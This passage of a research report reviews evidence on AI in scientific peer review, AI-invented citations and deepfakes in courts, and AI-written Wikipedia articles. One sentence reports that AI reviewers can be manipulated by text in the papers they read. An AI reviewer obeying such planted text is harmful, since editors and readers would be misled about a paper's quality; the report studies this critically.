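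There is also evidence that acceptance has become a less informative sign of a paper's quality, but it is narrower. It comes from one conference and a simulation, and most of the sharp drop in 2027 came from how ICLR set up its reviews. The *Organization Science* records can't confirm or contradict it, because their only measure of a paper's quality is the editors' own decision.

None of these records shows that more errors are getting through, because nobody checked whether the accepted papers were correct. To find out, independent experts would have to re-examine samples of papers accepted before and after the surge, without knowing which papers came from which period. The records also contain no data on public trust.

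## Controlled tests of AI and human reviewers

ICLR's ratings don't show which reviews an LLM wrote, and AI could make reviewing better or worse. If LLMs can find a paper's flaws, they could do much of the checking that journals and conferences lack. Otherwise, reviewers who hand the job to an LLM weaken peer review further.

### How many reviews LLMs write

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021, which predate ChatGPT, and on imitation reviews written by the model DeepSeek Reasoner. It then ran the detector on about 1,900 ICLR reviews a year and on 287 to 460 reviews a year from the journal *Nature Communications*. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used labels from the detector Pangram for all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews.

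| Year | ICLR, Shen and Wang's detector | ICLR, Pangram | *Nature Communications*, Shen and Wang's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | – | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | – | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | – | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | – | 12.3% |
| 2026 | – | 21% | – |

The 20% and 21% figures come from different detectors, so they don't show that use at ICLR had levelled off. Both count only reviews that look AI-written throughout, and lighter use is more common. Shen and Wang cite Pangram's finding that more than half of the ICLR 2026 reviews showed some sign of AI. At *Organization Science*, the share was above 30% by early 2026.

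Pangram seems to rarely mistake human-written reviews for AI-generated ones. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram labelled none of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, and only 12 as AI-edited. Shen and Wang's detector is less well tested. All its AI-written training examples came from one model and one prompt, so it may miss reviews written by other models.

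A high score also doesn't establish that an LLM judged the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites evidence that detectors often class a review as LLM-written when an LLM only polished a person's writing. Some of the 21% could therefore contain a human reviewer's opinions in an LLM's words.

### How AI-written reviews differ

In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews by topic. More of the text in LLM-assisted reviews summarised the paper, and less of it discussed originality. Since ChatGPT's release, reviews overall have also become longer and more fluent, especially those by reviewers who said they were unsure of their judgment. Such reviewers might have had little to say about originality anyway, so the LLM may not be the only cause of the difference in topics.

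Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI-written reviews also resemble one another. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, AI-written reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.486 versus 0.467).

The gap was much larger when AI agents reviewed 60 of the papers with no human involved. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646 and Claude's 0.553, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human ones, at 0.882 versus 0.811. One stock phrase about how the method handles something appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1%.

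Part of this similarity is only in style, because the measure reflects wording as well as content. But the gap widened when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the weaknesses and questions, the parts an editor most needs. Similarity there is a problem because a second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first one missed.

### Which scores predicted ICLR's decisions

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI-written reviews predicted which papers ICLR accepted. They used AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Scores that carry no information have an AUC of 0.5, and scores that rank every accepted paper above every rejected one have an AUC of 1.

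On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI score 0.71. However, the comparison favours the human reviews, because ICLR's area chairs read these same reviews before deciding and may have discounted the ones that looked AI-written. That would lower the AUC for AI scores even if they were just as accurate as the human scores.

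The human average also usually combined more scores, which removes some of the noise, since a paper had about four reviews and LLMs wrote only a fifth of them. The test is good evidence that ICLR's decisions followed human scores more closely than LLM scores, but it can't establish that the human scores were better.

### Whether a panel of AI reviewers helps

In the simulation with 60 papers, the AI agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) found nearly the same agreement, 0.48, among reviewers built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Two human reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2026 paper correlate at only about 0.20, so the 0.15 is weaker evidence against the AI agents than it would be if human reviewers agreed closely. Agreement among LLMs is weak evidence of accuracy,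 since models that make the same errors will also agree.

*THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a larger test that Wei and colleagues ran with newer models. Eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. As a panel, they agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is close to the number of reviewers a conference paper gets, so the panel would be useful to an organiser who can't find enough people, but it is far short of eight independent opinions.

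The eight models together did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, though some of those criticisms may have been trivial or wrong. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human reviewers' ratings.

Wei and colleagues then had nine AI systems decide which papers to accept. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison has the same flaw as the AUC comparison, because the conferences based their decisions on those human reviews.

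### Scores that are too generous

Older open-weight models, which anyone can download, give almost every paper a high score. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine of them, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and found that they scored papers 3 to 5 points above human reviewers on a ten-point scale. As one would expect from models that score almost everything high, they were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that people had rated 3 or lower, but by about one point or less on papers rated 7 or higher.

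*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average score of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers. Changing the authors' supposed affiliations did not change the scores, so these two models showed no favouritism towards prestigious institutions.

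Newer models also tend to give higher scores than human reviewers. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. An organiser could correct for this by subtracting a constant, as long as the model still ranks good papers above bad ones. In Alharbi's test, the model's scores barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, a problem that no adjustment to the scores can fix.

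### Finding planted errors

Agreement with human reviewers is a poor test of whether an LLM can find mistakes, because the human reviewers may have missed them too. Several researchers have therefore planted errors in papers and counted how many the LLMs reported.

Alharbi inserted 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, into 55 of the ICLR papers. The two models found 12.1% of them. Telling the models to check numbers and figures against the text raised the share to 22.2%. Supplying the figures made the models find fewer errors and give higher scores. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

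Pixtral Large dates from November 2024, and later tests have produced much better results. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, which suggests that different systems catch different mistakes. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information, which is harder to notice than a wrong statement.

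*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) planted one serious flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current LLMs, two proprietary and two open-weight, each found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Detection therefore depends heavily on the model, and an editor who receives an AI-written review usually won't know which model wrote it.

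These rates are hard to compare because planted errors vary in difficulty. Those in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) range from "affect" in place of "effect" to a contradiction between a paper's methods and its experiments. The rates are also hard to compare with human performance, since none of the three tests gave the altered papers to human reviewers. Human reviewers have done poorly in similar tests, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two in which they found on average about 2 of 8 planted errors and 2.6 of 9, less than 30% in both. The best current AI systems may well be better at finding this kind of mistake.

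An LLM reviewer may find an error in a paper without lowering the paper's score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested LLMs on 60 papers too recent to be in their training data, with one or five numbers in each changed to contradict the rest of the paper. The reviews often quoted the wrong numbers, yet the scores hardly fell. An editor who read such a review closely might spot the problem, but a conference that sorted papers by AI score would miss it.

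### False alarms

A reviewer who objects to everything will find every flaw, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions have a serious error, and an AI reviewer flags 70% of those but also 30% of the sound ones. It would flag 340 papers, and someone would have to check all of them to find the 70 with a serious error.

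Hamroun's results suggest that false alarms are common. Before planting any flaws, Hamroun asked the same four LLMs to review the articles. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, even though every article had already passed review at a leading journal. One model did so in 17.5% of its reviews and another in all of them. Some of the criticism may have been justified, since good journals do publish flawed papers. But when a model gives all 200 articles the same verdict, an editor can't use that verdict to identify which ones have problems.

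### Attention to the appendix

The newest models in any of these tests often draw their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) to review papers with long appendices. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. The older GPT-5 stayed below 30%, so the tendency has grown as models have improved.

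Ghosh and colleagues call this a bias, because the models tend to raise small statistical details and ask for more experiments but seldom question the paper's main idea. That wastes authors' time if an editor treats every objection as equally serious. It could also be a strength, since authors often put proofs and experimental details in the appendix, and human reviewers may skip it only because they are short of time. Ghosh and colleagues measured where the criticisms came from and what they were about, but not how many were correct.

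Their data also give a rough measure of AI use without a text detector. In reviews submitted to ICLR, the share of criticisms involving the appendix was 6% to 10% for the 2021 to 2025 editions, then 11.3% for 2026 and 27.6% for 2027. If people still draw 8.4% of their criticisms from the appendix and LLMs draw 62%, then LLMs supplied about 36% of the criticisms in the 2027 reviews. This estimate could be wrong if human reviewers have changed their habits or appendices have become more important.

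### Where AI did better than human reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case for AI. The study used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before submission. The experts wrote 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers. In one version, it had the same instructions as the experts and no web access.

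A different company's model, GPT-5.5, compared the reviews without being told who had written them. It favored Claude's by wide margins on every criterion. Former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs and also preferred the AI reviews. Claude invented no sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the experts' rate. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether writing style explained GPT-5.5's preference.

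Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington tested advice to authors, which is only part of what a journal needs from reviewers. The Harvard service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The study also didn't measure whether the advice improved the papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help authors improve their work but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

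Authors seeking publication also have a reason to deceive the reviewer, unlike authors seeking advice on a draft. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers can be manipulated by the text they read. The Harvard papers were also serious work by faculty members. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) propose an AI check that would turn back weak papers before people read them, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested one on the low-effort submissions it is meant to stop.

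### AI as an addition to human review

AI may be most useful for finding problems that human reviewers tend to miss. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four Claude agents with graduate students who had reviewed 72 of each other's data-analysis projects. The agents and the students found largely different problems. The agents were particularly good at finding mistakes in how the students carried out their analyses, which human reviewers may not have time to look for. The students had to submit working code, which many journals don't require, so the agents might find less in an ordinary submission.

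The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors, reviewers and organisers returned 5,834 survey responses. On average, respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, according to Baumann and colleagues. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The survey measured what people found helpful, and an author can find a review helpful even if it missed the paper's worst mistake.

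In a randomized trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, ICLR 2025 used an LLM to comment on the reviews instead of the papers. Some reviewers received this feedback and could revise their reviews or ignore it. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of those who received feedback updated their reviews. This is encouraging because the human reviewers still made the judgments, and the LLM only prompted them to reconsider what they had written.

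Some reviewers would have revised their reviews without feedback, so the effect of the feedback is the difference between the 27% and the revision rate in the group that received none. Feedback may also make a review clearer or more polite without making the reviewer any better at detecting a bad paper. To test that, organisers could plant errors in a few papers, with the authors' consent, and compare how many the reviewers catch with and without feedback. The trial took place in late 2024, with weaker models than reviewers have now.

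## Court records of invented citations and doubtful evidence

One might expect courts to catch far more invented references than journals do, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up the other's citations.

A false citation can also do more harm in court. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, judges follow earlier decisions, and a higher court's decision binds the courts below it, so a lawyer who cites a case is telling the judge what the law is. If the case is invented, the judge may apply a rule that no court ever made, and later courts may follow that decision.

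### What invented citations cost the other side

The first famous example was Mata v. Avianca. In March 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the man's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. That June the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote that line.

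A party that exposes fabricated material in an opponent's brief may have to challenge the corrected version too. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

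In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a federal court in Oregon called a similar correction a cover-up. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported. They had to pay $110,204.38, the largest amount that Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found among US cases involving lawyers.

Most lawyers pay far less. Vaquill counted 587 such cases, and the median payment was $3,000 among the 158 that recorded one. If the opposing lawyer bills $400 an hour, that covers seven and a half hours of work. The opponent may receive less, because the figures include penalties as well as awards of legal fees.

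### What the Charlotin database counts

Vaquill's figures come from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation. The database leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and any fake citation that no court discussed. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

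The database had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Some of the growth reflects cases being found more easily, since Charlotin relies partly on tips and the database became well known.

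As of 12 October 2026, 1,492 of the cases were from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in just over nine months of 2026.

Britain has fewer known cases. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed ones by October. Most come from people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals, but a senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The citation apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*

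The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Part of the decline probably reflects delays in recording cases. Charlotin added 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. More such additions could narrow the 86-case gap between the first and third quarters.

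### Why the count can't give a rate

Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. The number of filings with invented citations is therefore unknown, as is the share that courts catch.

A rough comparison shows only that caught cases are rare. US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Even if all 1,492 US entries had come from those cases, they would make up only 0.24% of them. The true share of cases with a known fake is smaller, because the entries cover more than three years and include state courts, which handle the vast majority of US cases.

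Researchers could estimate the rate of invented citations by looking up every citation in a random sample of briefs and using briefs from before ChatGPT as a baseline, much as Zhao and colleagues did with scientific papers. Hicks describes a free tool that developers can already use to check citations against more than 18 million in CourtListener, a public archive of court records.

One entry from January 2026 suggests that courts miss some fakes. In Mendez v. City of Topeka, a federal court warned a self-represented man about AI without establishing whether his brief contained anything invented. Charlotin's software then found at least two invented items and several misdescribed sources in it.

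### When the judge's own order is wrong

An invented citation does the most harm when a judge adopts it. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case, Shahid v. Esaam, because the order relied on two cases that don't seem to exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted it for the judge to sign, which is common practice in busy courts. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal.

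Two federal judges withdrew rulings the following month. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with false quotations and misstated outcomes, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order naming people who were not parties to the case. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

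The parties noticed the errors in all three cases, so opponents can correct a judge as well as each other. But they noticed them only after the court had ruled, when correcting a mistake may require an appeal. Someone without a lawyer might never find out that the order was wrong. Three cases are too few to tell how often this happens. Charlotin's database also lists some decisions in which a party alleged that the judge had used AI, but nobody confirmed it.

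### Five kinds of citation error

Looking up a case can expose only some false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a Princeton University blog post, sort the errors they found in court filings into five kinds:

1. The cited case does not exist.
2. The citation leads to a real case, but not the one named.
3. The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the quotation or support the point.
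4. The quoted words do not appear exactly in the case.
5. The case is real and correctly cited, but does not stand for the rule the lawyer takes from it.

Software can find the first two by searching an index. Finding the other three requires the text of the decision, and the fifth, an unsupported citation, also requires someone to judge what the decision means.

Liu and colleagues planted these errors in excerpts from briefs, most of them filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and asked five AI models to find them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best when it could search legal databases and the web, catching 82.8% of the errors overall. It caught every nonexistent case, 97.1% of the mismatched names, 82.6% of the misquotations and 84.0% of the misrepresented cases. It also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as a wrong volume number.

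GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Liu and colleagues therefore want courts to publish all their decisions for free in an official format. They also suggest that courts screen filings automatically, at or before filing, so that clerks can spend less time looking for fake cases and more time helping people without lawyers.

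Screening would move some of the checking from opponents to the court, which is fairer if the screening works. The court would also need to know how often the software flags correct citations. At a rate of 2%, a brief with 50 correct citations would receive one false alarm on average, and a person without access to a paid database might struggle to answer it.

### Whether better AI tools will solve this

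Charlotin expects better technology to keep reducing invented citations, but Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in free versions of ChatGPT. They gave eight generations of its models about 100 legal drafting tasks each. The share of citations with errors dropped sharply after GPT-3.5, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Each task produced about ten citations. If errors occurred at random, a ten-citation draft by GPT-5.1 would have a 49% chance of containing at least one error. GPT-5.1 is now well behind OpenAI's newest models, so Charlotin may still be right about the tools people use today.

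Lawyers can pay for research tools that retrieve real decisions before answering, which should reduce fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that these tools still made errors 17% to 33% of the time in tests that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. Those rates are too old to describe current products.

Court orders show that lawyers still submit filings with errors after using AI tools sold to lawyers. In Farris, which a US appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. Roughly 30 to 40 of Vaquill's 587 entries name a product sold to lawyers. About 80% name no tool, and in most of those cases the court doesn't seem to have found out which one the lawyer used.

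As with scientific references, some of the remaining mistakes will be harder to see, because every case in a brief that contains them may be real. Hicks cites a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client could have defended or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

### Fabricated recordings and genuine ones called fake

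Courts also must decide whether photographs, recordings and documents are genuine. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a housing dispute, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes, which are realistic fake media made with AI. The judge had noticed a witness's odd voice and repeated facial expressions, flaws that a newer AI model might not produce.

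*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an informant in Texas gave the government fake recordings convincing enough for a federal indictment. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the court record, and the fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. It isn't known whether AI produced the recordings, so the case is better evidence that convincing fakes can lead to an indictment than that AI has made them common.

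Known disputes over deepfakes are rare in US federal courts. The courts' research body surveyed all federal trial judges in January 2026, and 931 of them, or 45%, replied. Only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen this happen once. The survey counted challenges, so it doesn't measure how many fakes went unchallenged. It also left out state courts, and Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who says fabricated images are a particular problem in family cases.

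The opposite risk is the liar's dividend, in which someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) describes R. v. Medow (2025), in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The tactic doesn't depend on recent AI. In Lee v. City of Troy, a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defendant won. A New York federal court reversed that judgment in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

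### Rules for AI evidence

US rulemakers have drafted two rules, one for deepfakes and one for evidence that openly comes from AI, such as a facial recognition match. Under the second, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, AI evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the same reliability tests as expert testimony. The draft normally requires an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

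The rule is not in force and may never be. The responsible committee received more than 70 written comments, then rewrote the draft in May 2026 and postponed a decision (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). After the committee met again in October, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

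Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. At present a party needs to offer only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that a recording is genuine, and a witness who knows the facts can usually provide it. The draft would change this in two steps:

1. A party that calls an item an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Saying "deepfake" is not enough.
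2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. A witness will ordinarily not be enough, because an honest witness can mistake a good fake for the real thing.

The first step protects people with genuine recordings from baseless attacks, but it also makes a good fake harder to challenge, especially for someone who can't afford a forensic expert. The committee's adviser listed eight kinds of evidence that a challenger might use, such as missing file data or gaps in the record of who held the file. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear, so the party that controls the file's history has an advantage.

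Furman's committee has so far kept this draft in reserve because courts have seen few deepfake disputes. Waiting avoids writing a rule for a problem that may change, but a federal rule takes years to adopt, and the survey can't count fakes that nobody detected.

The Canadian Judicial Council has advised judges on how to apply existing law to evidence that may be fake. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. In *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, Carolino (2026) describes a British report on AI-prepared documents in civil cases, which makes recommendations on witness statements, expert evidence and people without lawyers.

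### What sanctions and certification have changed

Penalties for invented citations have become harsher. In June 2026 a US appeals court fined the lawyers in Lnu v. Blanche $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also required their firm to certify its filings for two years. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief, which gives lawyers a reason to admit a mistake early.

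Other courts have considered general rules. UNC Law Library describes a new state rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered an AI certification rule and decided against it. Such rules may add little for US lawyers, who already take responsibility for a filing when they sign it.

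Neither approach has clearly worked. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept filing fake citations despite judges' orders on AI use, ethics opinions and training courses. New cases began to fall only in 2026, when courts were imposing heavier penalties and AI models were improving. Comparing courts that adopted certification with similar courts that didn't would help separate the two causes.

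### Who pays when the two sides check each other

Charlotin doesn't consider invented citations a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The known cases support this view in one respect, because opponents and judges caught many of the fakes before a ruling. Journals, by contrast, published most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from preprints.

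The check works best when both sides have lawyers and enough money at stake to justify reading each other's citations. Even then, the innocent side usually pays for the work first and may never recover the cost. Bloomberg Government reports that judges also complain of being distracted from the merits of their cases.

If a person without a lawyer files fake citations, the other side's client bears the cost, and courts are understandably reluctant to punish someone who didn't know better. Among 50 consecutive entries in Charlotin's database from January 2026, courts issued a warning, which doesn't reimburse anyone, to 16 of the 28 self-represented people and 5 of the 21 lawyers.

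People are least likely to catch an opposing lawyer's fake citations when they have no lawyer of their own. They may not know how to look up a case, and many decisions are available only in expensive databases. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge and clerks have to do all the checking.

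## Wikipedia's records of AI-written articles

Anyone can add text to Wikipedia, and volunteers often check it only after it is public. Wikipedia has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer in a court case, who has a reason to look up every citation. LLMs also write well in the neutral, encyclopedic tone that the site requires, which people promoting a product or a cause used to find hard to imitate.

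Sage Ross is the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, which trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross writes that editors used to judge newcomers partly by how coherently they wrote, and that editors are losing that signal, as journals are. Chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become worth manipulating.

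Wikipedia is unusually easy to study because it keeps every version of an article, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Researchers can run the same AI detector on articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, or trace a doubtful sentence to the account that added it. The main gap is deleted articles. Only administrators can see their text, so a sample of surviving articles leaves out many of the worst ones.

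### How much of Wikipedia AI has written

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5% of the new articles. About one percentage point of that could be false positives, but detectors also miss AI text, and Brooks and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. The flagged articles tended to be lower quality, and many were self-promotional or took one side of a controversy.

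In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the influence of LLMs at about 1% in certain categories of article. The two results are compatible, because most of the text in any category predates LLMs. For example, if new articles made up 5% of a category and AI wrote 5% of those, AI would have written only 0.25% of the category's articles.

Wiki Education ran Pangram on 3,078 new articles that people in its programmes had written since 2022, and Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. This is close to the figure from Brooks and colleagues only by coincidence, because it is an average over several years, including the months before ChatGPT, when Pangram flagged nothing. The share rose every term after that, so by 2025 it must have been well above 5.8%.

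According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the share of its students' text that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by mid-2026. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, not live articles. These students receive training and automatic warnings about AI, so the figure is weak evidence about other newcomers. Repeating Brooks and colleagues' test on articles from 2026 would give a better estimate of the current rate.

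### Real sources that don't support the text

In summer 2025, about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month reviewing the 178 flagged articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the articles, or about 12, contained invented sources, fewer than the staff had expected.

More than two thirds of the articles failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification this way. The audits of scientific papers didn't count such citations. Software that only checked whether the sources existed would have found nothing wrong with 93% of the articles.

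A Taiwanese news report by 林 gives the example of an AI-written passage in Wikipedia's article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited German and French works that exist but were irrelevant to its point, and the French one was about a different species.

Wiki Education's staff moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others to a few reliable sentences and proposed deleting the worst. Other editors objected to several of the proposed deletions, and under the procedure the staff used, an objection is enough to stop a deletion. Wiki Education believes the cleanup took far longer than creating the articles had. It also concludes that checking an AI-written article takes its staff much longer than researching and writing an article themselves.

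The study has no matched comparison group of articles that Pangram had passed, so some of these failures might have happened without AI. The failure rate measures how often readers can't confirm a claim from its source, and a claim that fails this check can still be true.

Newer models may do better, but in September 2026 Ross still saw the same weakness. Ross said that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that matching a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". At the same event, an art historian who teaches with Wikipedia reported finding at least one verification failure in every student text that Pangram had flagged.

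### Three rules in eight months

The volunteers who run English Wikipedia tightened its rules in three steps:

- **August 2025.** Administrators gained the power to delete some AI-generated articles immediately, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. An ordinary deletion discussion can leave an article up for a week. The faster route requires clear signs of machine generation, such as a leftover phrase in which the chatbot addresses its user.
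- **24 November 2025.** A new guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, said that LLMs "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". It did not cover additions to existing articles.
- **20 March 2026.** Editors banned the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite any article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use AI to help translate articles from other language editions.

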